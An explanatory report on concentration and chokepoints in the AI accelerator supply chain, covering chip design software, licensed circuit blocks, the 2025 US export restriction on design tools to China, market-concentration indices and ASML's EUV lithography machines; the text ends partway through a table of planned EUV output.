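# Chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain, from design software to shipped accelerators

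## How an AI accelerator is made and what counts as a chokepoint

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models need, sold as a finished package with its memory attached. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. No company makes an accelerator from start to finish. Each specialised stage of the supply chain has its own suppliers, and several stages have three or fewer.

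Accelerators are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They describe the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high margins and are protected by high barriers to entry. The computing power the world can add in a year therefore depends on a few companies.

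### From design to delivery

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD first describe what the accelerator's circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the description into a layout of transistors and checks it for errors. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from firms such as Arm so they don't have to design everything from scratch. When the layout has passed its checks, the designer sends the files to the factory, a step called tape-out.

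Most chip designers own no factory. They hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and the foundry for the most advanced chips is usually TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry starts with a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across, and builds many copies of the chip on it at once. One machine lays down a thin film of material, and another coats it with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern from a master plate called a photomask, and etching tools carve the pattern into the film. These steps repeat to build the chip layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print with it.

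Each copy of the chip cut from the wafer is called a die, and the share of dies that work is the yield. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N3 or N2. The number in the name is a label and need not match the size of anything on the chip. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, the main accelerators of 2025 use nodes in the 3- to 5-nanometre class.

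A processor die needs fast memory to be of much use. Memory makers stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then joins the HBM to the processor. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a layer that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, a multilayer board that connects the package to the server's circuit board. After testing, the accelerator is complete, and a server maker builds it into a rack with thousands of cheaper parts for networking, power and cooling.

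Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the dies about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and that packaging, which requires the HBM to be on hand, takes place about 8 weeks before. An accelerator that ships at the end of December contains dies from early September and was packaged in early November. These are central values within uncertain ranges, and they leave out both the design work before tape-out and the server assembly after shipment. Even with spare capacity at every stage, a new order would take about four months to fill. If one stage has no spare capacity, it is the binding constraint on total output, and extra dies or memory only pile up in front of it.

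The table names the leading firms. Its entries for toolmakers are based on Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to a Georgetown-linked database whose figures date from about 2021.

| Stage | What happens | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Engineers specify and lay out the processor | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (jointly with customers such as Google) |
| Design software (EDA) | Programs lay out and check the circuit | Synopsys, Cadence |
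| Licensed circuit designs | Designers buy ready-made blocks | Arm |
| EUV lithography machines | A toolmaker builds the printers for the finest patterns | ASML |
| Other chipmaking tools | Toolmakers supply coating, deposition, etching and cleaning equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Screen |
| Processor dies | A foundry turns wafers into working dies | TSMC, with Samsung well behind |
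| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers stack DRAM dies | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | A packager joins dies and HBM on an interposer | TSMC |
| Server assembly | Manufacturers build accelerators into servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Supermicro |

TSMC makes the dies and joins them to memory, so an accident or a blockade that stopped the company would stop both steps.

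### Three tests for a chokepoint

In this report, a stage is a chokepoint only if it has few suppliers, buyers cannot substitute something else, and a replacement would take years to build. People often use the word for any stage with few suppliers, but this stricter definition excludes some well-known cases of concentration.

Wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers around a factory, are probably not a chokepoint, even though Lin puts Japan's share of the market at 88 percent. Lin notes that the technology is relatively simple and that firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make it too. Losing the Japanese suppliers would disrupt supply for a time, but the others could probably scale up. Lin reaches a similar conclusion about the furnaces that grow silicon crystals.

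Whether a substitute exists depends on what the buyer is trying to make. Deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type that ASML and Japan's Nikon both sell, can mass-produce chips somewhat behind the leading edge. Lin notes wide reports that China's SMIC used them to make the 7-nanometre chips in Huawei phones. These machines are not an option for a designer who wants dies from the newest nodes.

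Replacement time is the hardest of the conditions to quantify because it depends on whether an existing supplier is adding capacity or a newcomer must first learn the trade. An undated overview by the think tank MacroPolo puts the time to build one EUV machine at 18 months. Only one firm knows how to build these machines, so its build time is a minimum for anyone else. For foundries, Carpinelli and colleagues point to plants that cost tens of billions of dollars and to know-how that rivals struggle to copy, including the long tuning of a production process until its yield makes economic sense. A rival with enough money could build a plant sooner than it could reach that yield.

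### Measuring concentration

Of the three conditions, concentration is the easiest to measure. The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. In a hypothetical market where three firms hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of sales, the index is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. Squaring gives the largest firm extra weight, so it has 60 percent of sales but contributes 78 percent of the index. A monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.2 in this example.

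The common reference point comes from the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023. Under *Guideline 1*, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The index is 2,000 for five equal firms and 1,667 for six, so the threshold falls between the two. Crossing it has no legal effect by itself. The agencies presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30 percent of it, but the companies may rebut the presumption. A merger of firms with percentage shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, so combining the two smaller firms in the invented market would raise it by 600.

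Many ordinary markets are above the threshold. *Concentration in Product Markets* (Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, 2021) found that the median concentration index in narrowly defined markets for American consumer goods and services fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019.

In August 2026 an economist at the State University of New York applied this scale to much of the AI supply chain (Akimitsu, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The results cover four stages of accelerator production and the cloud computing market. The last column of the table converts each index into the equivalent number of equal-sized firms.

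| Market | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design tools (EDA) | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The cloud companies that buy accelerators operate in a far less concentrated market than the firms that make the parts. Design tools have a surprisingly low concentration score of 2,030, slightly below the median consumer market of 2019, so the case for calling them a chokepoint has to rest on how hard they are to substitute and how long it would take to replace them.

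The index figures are less precise than their four digits suggest. Most come from market trackers, firms that estimate sales and capacity for paying clients: TrendForce for design tools and packaging, Counterpoint for memory, and Synergy for cloud. They describe 2025 markets, and Akimitsu warns that the trackers' chip shares change from quarter to quarter. Epoch AI points out that TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. The packaging index is the square of a single estimated share, 90 percent, so if the true share were 85 percent, the index would be 7,225 instead of 8,100. Akimitsu also leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that a source groups together, which makes each index a lower bound. This hardly matters for packaging, since a single rival with the entire remaining 10 percent would add only 100 points.

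Several stages have no index. Akimitsu reports only that one firm supplies about 86 percent of accelerators, Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge fabrication, five firms hold 90 percent of the silicon wafer market, and another five hold 70 percent of the chipmaking equipment market. Market shares can give a minimum index for some of these stages. A firm with 86 percent puts the accelerator index at 7,396 or more, and TSMC's share of advanced-node fabrication, about 90 percent by Epoch AI's estimate, implies at least 8,100 there. The equipment figure is less useful because it combines tools that cannot replace one another. Five equal firms sharing 70 percent would contribute only 980 points, even though the category includes the EUV machine, a monopoly. An etching tool cannot print a pattern, so adding its sales to those of lithography machines hides that monopoly.

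### Why a cheap input can stop production

A concentrated supplier might do harm by charging more or by failing to deliver. Which of these a buyer should fear depends on how much of the product's cost the input makes up. Suppose a product costs C per unit and uses a quantity x of some input at price p. The input's cost share is θ = px/C, and Akimitsu uses a standard result from the theory of cost minimisation:

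∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

The elasticity of a product's cost with respect to an input's price equals the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 30 percent of the cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises the product's cost by 0.3 percent.

Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and needs $10 of some chemical. If the price of the chemical doubles, the accelerator costs $10,010. If the price rises tenfold and the maker still uses the same amount, the accelerator costs $10,090, an increase of 0.9 percent that few buyers would notice. But if the chemical stops arriving, the maker can't produce the accelerator at all, so the danger with a cheap input is a shortage rather than a higher price. If the chemical can be stored for a year, a year's reserve would cost only 0.1 percent of a year's production costs.

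Akimitsu applies the result chiefly to minerals such as gallium, whose cost is negligible compared with that of a finished chip. The result needs adjusting for some other stages. Memory is an expensive part of an accelerator, so a rise in HBM prices also raises the final cost, and buyers have to worry about prices as well as shortages. A foundry that cannot buy another EUV machine can keep printing chips with the ones it has for as long as it can keep them in repair, so its growth would suffer before its existing output did.

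### What a high index proves

Many economists distrust arguments that infer market power from concentration. Market power is a firm's ability to influence the price at which it sells, and so to keep that price above the cost of producing one more unit. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, explains the objection using two models with opposite implications.

In the Cournot model, firms sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to make. Each firm's margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand. The average margin, weighted by market share, equals the HHI (with shares as fractions) divided by that elasticity. In the invented market above, the HHI is 0.46, so with an elasticity of 2 the average margin is 23 percent of the price. In this model, higher concentration goes with more market power, which is the assumption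 behind the merger guidelines.

In the other model, firms with different costs sell slightly different varieties of a product. If buyers become more willing to switch between varieties, high-cost firms can no longer survive, low-cost firms take over their customers, and margins shrink. Concentration rises because competition has intensified. Syverson concludes that concentration results from competition rather than causing it, and that concentration alone does not show whether competition is strong or weak. Miller, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI*, reject statistical estimates of the index's effect on prices for a similar reason, although they hold that economic theory is consistent with the legal presumption against mergers in concentrated markets.

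Another objection concerns how the markets are defined. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024) argue in *Trends in Competition in the United States* that concentration figures can be informative about market power only if the products counted are reasonable substitutes for one another. Akimitsu replies that the AI figures meet this standard because each market is a single production step that a buyer cannot bypass.

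The reply is sound for EUV machines, but packaging needs more care. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so if the market is defined as CoWoS, TSMC's share will be near 100 percent whatever its rivals do. If the market is defined as all packaging and testing, as MacroPolo defines it, the dominant firms are ASE, Amkor and JCET, and TSMC isn't on the list. The right market for accelerators is between these two and includes every process that can join HBM to a large processor die. TSMC probably dominates that market too, but showing this requires looking at what rivals can actually deliver.

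Syverson's main point holds even when the market is well defined. ASML and TSMC may hold their positions because they did the work better than anyone else, and Akimitsu concedes that a high share need not bring power over prices where entry is easy or the buyer is powerful. Showing that a supplier overcharges would require evidence about its prices and costs. But the index does measure something relevant to chokepoints, because if a fire or an export ban removes the only supplier, its customers are equally stuck whether or not it won its monopoly fairly.

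### Firms and countries

A stage can look more concentrated when measured by country than by firm. If the two larger of the three invented firms are in the same country, the index by firm is still 4,600, but the country shares are 90 and 10 percent, which gives an index of 8,200.

Design software is much more concentrated by country than by firm. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of 2,030 from firms' market shares. Lin credits the United States with 96 percent of the market, and that share alone puts the index by country at 9,216 or higher, although Lin's data are about four years older. A customer can switch from one American vendor to another, but has almost nowhere to go if Washington cuts it off from all of them.

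Akimitsu's wider comparison mixes counts by country with counts by firm. Gallium scores 9,804 because China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, while advanced packaging scores 8,100 because of one company. The two scores are not comparable, because the gallium figure does not show how many Chinese producers compete with one another. Counting firms is the right way to judge exposure to a factory fire, a bankruptcy or a price rise, while counting by country is better for earthquakes, wars and export licences. For those country-level risks, a plant's location can matter as much as its owner's nationality.

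## Chip design software and licensed circuit designs

An advanced processor contains 50 to 200 billion transistors, far too many for engineers to place by hand, so they rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three vendors supply most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA. Siemens EDA was formerly Mentor Graphics, an American company that the German group Siemens bought in 2017. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the three vendors make money. Many of its figures are estimates because the vendors publish no price lists.

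### From hardware description to tape-out

Engineers start by describing the circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. The resulting register-transfer level (RTL) code specifies what data the chip stores and what it computes from them at each clock tick, but does not yet specify any transistors.

Logic synthesis takes the RTL code and a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits suited to the foundry's process. It produces a netlist, a list of cells and the connections between them. Placement and routing software then positions every cell and draws billions of wires to produce a layout. This takes dozens of attempts over two to three months, because a change that makes the chip faster may also make it larger or hotter.

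The timing and power checks take in the layout and calculate how the finished chip would behave. On each tick a signal leaves one storage element, passes through some logic and must reach the next element before the following tick:

t(launch) + t(path) + t(setup) ≤ T

Here T is the time between clock ticks, t(launch) is the delay before the signal leaves, t(path) is the delay through cells and wires, and t(setup) is how long before the next tick the signal must arrive. Suppose T is 500 picoseconds and the other three values are 40, 430 and 20. The signal arrives with 10 picoseconds to spare. If heat or a low voltage slows the path by 5 percent, the total rises to 511.5 picoseconds, which exceeds T, and the chip fails at that clock speed. Designers therefore repeat the check for many combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. Kundojjala and colleagues put the number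 at 5 to 7 combinations for a 28-nanometre chip and 20 to 30 or more at 3 nanometres.

Physical verification checks that the layout follows the foundry's manufacturing rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nanometres, and that the drawn shapes match the intended circuit. Engineers fix the violations it finds. When none remain, they send the layout file to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and the foundry has the photomasks made from it.

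At the same time, engineers test whether the design computes the right answers. They simulate it on ordinary computers and load it into emulators, special machines that imitate the chip fast enough to run real software. A flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation. All this testing, called verification, takes about 65 percent of design time. The full design process takes 12 to 24 months for chips at 7 nanometres and below.

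### Why customers rarely switch

For each process, a foundry supplies a process design kit, a set of files that gives design tools the manufacturing rules, transistor models and other data. The foundry develops the kit with the EDA vendors about two years before production begins. A new vendor would therefore need the foundry's cooperation long before it had customers for that process. Foundries also specify which tools customers must use for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require layouts to pass checks in Siemens's Calibre software. In September 2025, according to ABI Research, TSMC expanded its partnerships with the three vendors to certify design flows for its latest processes.

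The tools also depend on one another. If a team changes its synthesis software, it has to repeat placement, routing and every later check. Large customers usually buy bundles of tools under multi-year contracts, so a rival with one better product competes against a tool the customer has already paid for.

A set of masks at the leading edge costs about $40 million, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a failed tape-out costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by 6 to 12 months. Even ignoring sales lost to the delay, using an unfamiliar tool to save $2 million would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of failure by less than 2 to 4 percentage points. Few customers could be that sure about a newcomer. Most who announce an evaluation of a rival accept a discount of 15 to 25 percent from their existing vendor and never finish the evaluation.

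Emulators are physical machines, which makes it even harder for customers to switch suppliers. A company that has bought $50 million of Cadence's Palladium systems writes off the cost over five to seven years and builds up millions of lines of test code written for them.

Acquisitions brought many of the tools under the same owners. In the largest recent purchase, which closed in July 2025, Synopsys bought the simulation company Ansys for $35 billion. According to CNA's *Synopsys rolls out new software tools for designing AI chips*, the reason is that flagship processors now combine several dies, and heat can make one warp and crack away from its neighbour. Designers want to find such faults before they build anything.

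Buying software is also safer than rewriting it. Mentor Graphics was the largest vendor in the late 1980s, but it tried to rebuild its whole software suite, missed its deadlines by years and in 1992 released a slow, faulty product. Cadence overtook it in the meantime. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that no start-up could replicate a full platform from scratch. One failure more than thirty years ago is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but market shares since then are consistent with it. The only large shift that Kundojjala and colleagues report in the past decade or so was in placement and routing, where Cadence gained 10 to 15 percentage points between 2015 and 2020, mostly from Synopsys. This shows that a new product can win customers, but Cadence was a vendor they already used.

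### What the market shares measure

The concentration index of 2,030 for design tools combines products that cannot replace one another. TrendForce gives Synopsys 31 percent of the 2024 market, Cadence 30 percent and Siemens 13 percent, and the squares of these shares sum to 2,030. The estimates by Kundojjala and colleagues for individual tasks are much higher. The table's last column squares the lower end of each estimated share and leaves out smaller rivals, so its values are minimums.

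| Task | Leading tools and estimated shares | Minimum HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler, 84–85% | 7,056 |
| Timing checks | Synopsys PrimeTime, over 90% | 8,100 |
| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre, over 85% | 7,225 |
| Functional simulation | Synopsys VCS, 45–50%; Cadence Xcelium, 40–45% | 3,625 |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium, 55–60%; Synopsys ZeBu, 35–40% | 4,250 |

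Siemens has the smallest overall market share of the three vendors but one of the strongest positions. A designer who lost access to Siemens's Calibre could not replace it by buying more from Synopsys, so for several tasks the vendors are complements more than competitors. Measured by task, design software meets the tests for a chokepoint much more clearly than its overall index suggests.

Other published totals differ because they cover different things. Kundojjala and colleagues credit the three vendors with over 85 percent of an $18 billion market in 2025, but their total includes Ansys, emulators and the vendors' own licensed circuit blocks. It cannot include Arm, because the three vendors account for about $16 billion of it and the remaining $2 billion is less than half of Arm's revenue.

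The 96 percent American share that Lin reports from data of about 2021 depends on whether Siemens EDA counts as American or German. TrendForce's *New US EDA Software Ban May Affect China's Advanced IC Design* (2022) gives Siemens 13 percent of the 2021 market and the three firms together 75 percent. If Siemens EDA were German, the American share could be no higher than 87 percent, so the 96 percent figure makes sense only if the company counts as American. An essay on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) does classify it as a US-based subsidiary. Smaller American vendors, such as the then independent Ansys, would have to supply the other 21 points. Lin and TrendForce may also define the market differently, so the match is approximate.

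### Licensed circuit blocks

Licensed ready-made circuit blocks, known in the industry as semiconductor intellectual property, now bring in more money than any single category of design software. The *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026) from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, reports $2.33 billion in revenue from licensed blocks in the first quarter of 2026, or 41 percent of the $5.75 billion total for design software, blocks and related services.

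An accelerator needs interfaces to its high-bandwidth memory, high-speed links to other chips and, in many designs, small general-purpose processor cores to manage the work. Arm, the best-known seller of processor cores, earned nearly $5 billion in its 2026 financial year, about half of it from royalties, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles*. In Lin's older figures, Arm has 43 percent of the market for core blocks and American firms have 52 percent. Synopsys and Cadence are among the main sellers of memory interfaces and links. Kundojjala and colleagues put their block revenues at $1.7 billion and more than $0.7 billion, respectively. Rambus is a smaller supplier.

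An interface block has to work electrically as well as logically, so its seller must adapt it to each manufacturing process. Synopsys did not have blocks ready for Intel's 18A process when customers began designing for it, and Cadence won some of those early orders. Because customers can go to another supplier when a block is missing, this market is less rigid than the one for sign-off tools.

A company that cannot get a licence can instead build control processors on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a fee. A large designer can also develop its own interfaces or hire a firm such as Broadcom or Marvell to supply them. These alternatives all take engineering time, and software written for Arm cores would need converting. Still, licensed blocks as a group are a weaker chokepoint than the design tools. The hardest blocks to replace are probably the fastest interfaces on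 the newest nodes, where few sellers have a version already proven in silicon.

### The restriction of May to July 2025

Until May 2025, American controls on chip design software targeted particular buyers or technologies. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in 2019 and restricted software for a new type of transistor in 2022. In late May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the three large vendors letters covering all their Chinese business.

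Cadence's letter required a government licence for design software and related technology whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. The Bureau normally uses such letters to restrict sales to named buyers. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes using them to cover a whole country as new. The Bureau cited the risk of military use as its reason.

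The vendors reacted within days. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) cites a source at a Chinese chip designer who said that by 29 May Chinese customers could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, though Synopsys's software was still available. Synopsys received its own letter that day and later also restricted products. Siemens's German ownership did not protect its Chinese customers, which supports counting the company as American when assessing the risk of an export ban.

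Chinese designers kept the software they had already installed. The letters barred updates, patches and other services, so a team in the middle of a project could continue, but it could not get a fix for a fault or a version suited to a new process design kit. A longer ban would have done more damage, because installed copies would probably have stopped working as contracts ended. Most contracts now run for a fixed term, and a customer who stops paying loses access.

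The White House had imposed the restriction as one of several responses to China's limits on rare-earth exports. Hawkins reports in *US lifts chip design software curbs on China in trade deal* (Bloomberg) that it ended through a deal in which Washington would allow shipments of design software, ethane and jet engines if Beijing first sped up export approvals for critical minerals. China also had some leverage over the vendors. Its antitrust regulator reportedly delayed approval of the Ansys takeover while the restriction was in force, according to TrendForce.

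The Bureau withdrew the restriction on 2 July, 40 days after the date of Cadence's letter, and Synopsys (2025) announced the withdrawal the same day. Siemens restored full access at once, and Synopsys told its staff to expect normal service within three business days.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, told Bloomberg that the restriction would have dealt a "decisive blow" to the schedule for Huawei's next chips. It lasted forty days, which was too short to test that forecast. The longer-term effect is also unclear from sales figures. Synopsys's Chinese revenue, excluding Ansys, fell 22 percent in its 2025 financial year, and its managers acknowledged that customers they could not serve were turning to local suppliers. But Cadence, under the same restriction, sold more in China that year than it had forecast. The three vendors' share of the Chinese market had also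 been falling before the letters, as Chinese firms improved their own tools. According to The Republic of Agora, it fell from about 90 percent to about 70 percent over roughly six years.

The US government has since tightened other controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists changes in the chip rule of 19 November 2026 that cover data centres, accelerator exports and the conditions under which foundries may serve certain chip designers, but it lists no licence requirement for design software.

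### Why a cutoff acts slowly

Vendors can issue more design software licences at almost no cost, so rising demand for accelerators does not cause a shortage of the software, as it can with memory or packaging. Emulators are the exception because they are physical machines that have to be built, and Cadence began 2026 with a record backlog of hardware orders. Skilled engineers are also scarce, and more licences would not fix that shortage.

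A government can still withhold the software, but the effect on shipments would be delayed because the foundry already holds the masks for existing accelerators and can keep making them. If a designer had to abandon a new project on the day of a ban, it would lose a chip that was 12 to 24 months from tape-out. Epoch AI estimates that finished accelerators ship about four months after their dies are made, so the loss would appear 16 to 28 months after the ban. Projects close to tape-out could be affected sooner if they needed an update to pass their final checks. In both cases, the designer would lose better chips in future years while its current output continued.

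The long delay gives a government time to bargain before the harm becomes permanent, as happened in 2025, but it also gives the other side time to look for alternatives. Lin also points out that software and circuit designs are easier to transfer than machines, which makes this stage harder to control over the long run. A design file fits on a disk, so it is harder to physically keep from a rival than an EUV machine in a foundry.

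### AI-driven and open-source tools

By late 2026 all three vendors were selling AI agents that write RTL code, run tests and fix errors. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collects their claims. Cadence reports that one testing cycle fell from five weeks to less than a day, and Synopsys reports reaching validated code up to 50 times faster. Fujitsu, a customer, reports a gain of 10 to 30 percent in writing the code. These figures measure different tasks, and all come from vendors or their customers. Gains in layout are harder to find because a single tool run can take hours or days, however quickly the agent decides what to try next.

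These agents still use the established software to check their work, and an agent that tries hundreds of layouts runs that software more than an engineer who tries ten. This helps the three vendors, because many customers now pay for pools of usage credits. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can multiply the credits a project consumes by three to five.

OpenAI was better equipped than most companies to avoid the established design tools. Its models helped it and Broadcom take its first accelerator, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Yet in September 2026 it agreed to license Synopsys's software and train a model to operate it. The two companies will share the revenue, according to their *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*. Amazon signed an agreement with Synopsys worth more than $1 billion at about the same time, according to the German investor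 page *Synopsys Aktie* (2026).

The most direct challenge comes from Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two researchers who helped develop AlphaChip, the Google system used in the layout of several TPU generations. Ricursive has raised $335 million from backers including Nvidia, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that it plans to cover synthesis, placement, routing and the final checks. If it succeeds, it would compete with the incumbents' core products, but foundries would still have to accept its checks. Another start-up, Cognichip, concentrates on the earlier steps, where a newcomer needs less from the foundry. It claims more than 40 customer engagements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

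None of this had visibly weakened the three vendors by late 2026. In August, Chang (2026) reported in *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook* that Synopsys's quarterly revenue had risen 42.4 percent to $2.48 billion. Most of the increase came from buying Ansys. Without Ansys, Kundojjala and colleagues expected growth of only 7 to 8 percent for the year, which is slower than the industry's recent average. They attribute the weakness mainly to licensed circuit designs and China, not to AI competitors.

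Open-source tools have made less headway at the leading edge. Small teams have made working chips using Yosys for synthesis and OpenROAD for placement and routing, often on old processes whose design kits are public. A team that used free tools to lay out a 3-nanometre accelerator would still need TSMC's confidential design kit, and its layout would have to pass Calibre's checks. These foundry requirements are better evidence of the tools' limited headway than revenue shares, which don't measure how widely people use free software.

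## Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines

Once the photomasks are ready, lithography machines print their patterns on the wafer. The smallest feature a machine can print depends on its light and its optics. In ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, the company gives the relation as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print, called the critical dimension (CD), is given by CD = k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures the range of angles the optics gather, and k₁ depends on the process. A standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33. It prints 13-nanometre features in one exposure, which implies a k₁ of about 0.32. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises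 the NA to 1.35. With the same k₁, they would print 46-nanometre features. Even with a k₁ of 0.25, the physical minimum for dense lines in a single exposure, they would reach only 36 nanometres.

### How the machine works

The machine makes its 13.5-nanometre light from hot tin because no ordinary lamp or laser emits enough of it. A generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, according to the website Live in the Future, and a carbon dioxide laser hits each one in flight. Two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and a third, much stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light, according to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, in a March 2026 podcast interview.

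Air and glass both absorb extreme-ultraviolet light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even a good one absorbs about 30 percent of the light that hits it. Six mirrors stand between the mask and the wafer, so only about 12 percent of the light that leaves the mask reaches the wafer. More is lost before the mask, so a stronger source makes the whole machine faster.

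The mask is also a mirror, with absorbing material wherever the pattern should be dark. The optics shrink its image and project it onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The light covers only a narrow strip at a time, so the mask and wafer move in opposite directions to sweep the strip across a field of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then shifts to the next field. Patel puts the accelerations at about nine times gravity, and each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. The current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds.

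ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and reassembles it, which takes months.

### What older machines can replace

DUV machines still print most layers of an advanced chip. Patel counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3-nanometre wafer, of which 20 need EUV. A factory without EUV can split each of those fine patterns across several coarser masks and print them one after another. This technique, called multiple patterning, is how SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines.

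If each of the 20 EUV layers took three DUV exposures, the wafer would need 110 exposures instead of 70. Each of the 40 extra exposures would require another mask and more coating and etching. If each also spoiled 0.5 percent of the dies, the factory would lose 18 percent of them in total. These numbers are invented, but ASML lists fewer masks, fewer process steps and better yield as benefits of EUV. The disadvantage of using DUV grows at newer nodes, where finer patterns need more exposures and tighter alignment.

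A chipmaker that took this route would still depend partly on ASML. Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in DUV, but ASML expects to ship about 130 water-immersion DUV machines in 2026, and customers want more of those too.

### Why ASML has no rival

EUV took decades to become a product. Zeiss, the German optics company, hosted a workshop in 1995 that it considers an important milestone in Europe's effort. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first system meant for mass production in 2018. In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, together bought 23 percent of the company and promised €1.38 billion for research that included EUV. A newcomer would have to raise similar sums, and its most likely customers already have factories full of ASML's machines.

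ASML buys about 80 percent of its materials by value from outside suppliers and has a single source for the most difficult parts. Zeiss makes the mirrors and other optics under an exclusive arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) cites a warning in ASML's annual report that, without Zeiss's production, the company "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." Only two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, can build the optical columns. Trumpf, another German firm, supplies the lasers that hit the tin in the light source. ASML owns Cymer, the Californian company that makes the light source.

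ASML helps finance Zeiss's growth. At the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss's semiconductor division €1.91 billion and paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics. This money does little to speed up production, because polishing and testing a mirror takes months. Construction is also slow. Zeiss is adding 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen, and Tom's Hardware reported that staff were moving into the first building four years after work began. That building contains offices (Zeiss, 2026), so it does not by itself increase mirror output.

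Sources disagree on whether Zeiss limits ASML's output today. The annual report lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit on how many systems ASML can produce. Zeiss has been the bottleneck twice before, when chipmakers first adopted EUV in volume and during the pandemic chip boom (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). But Zeiss told Bloomberg in the summer of 2026 that it could expand further, and in October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that neither Zeiss nor the rest of the supply chain was the limiting factor. These statements are compatible if Zeiss can meet ASML's present plans but not a much larger increase. There is less evidence about Trumpf. Live in the Future quotes an assurance that Trumpf can meet ASML's EUV demand for three years, but it is unclear when the assurance was given.

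### Planned output

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In its July 2026 results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines and planned to add 30 percent for 2027. It was only "investigating" a further 30 percent for 2028.

| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
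| 2025 | 44 | Shipments, as reported in the press |
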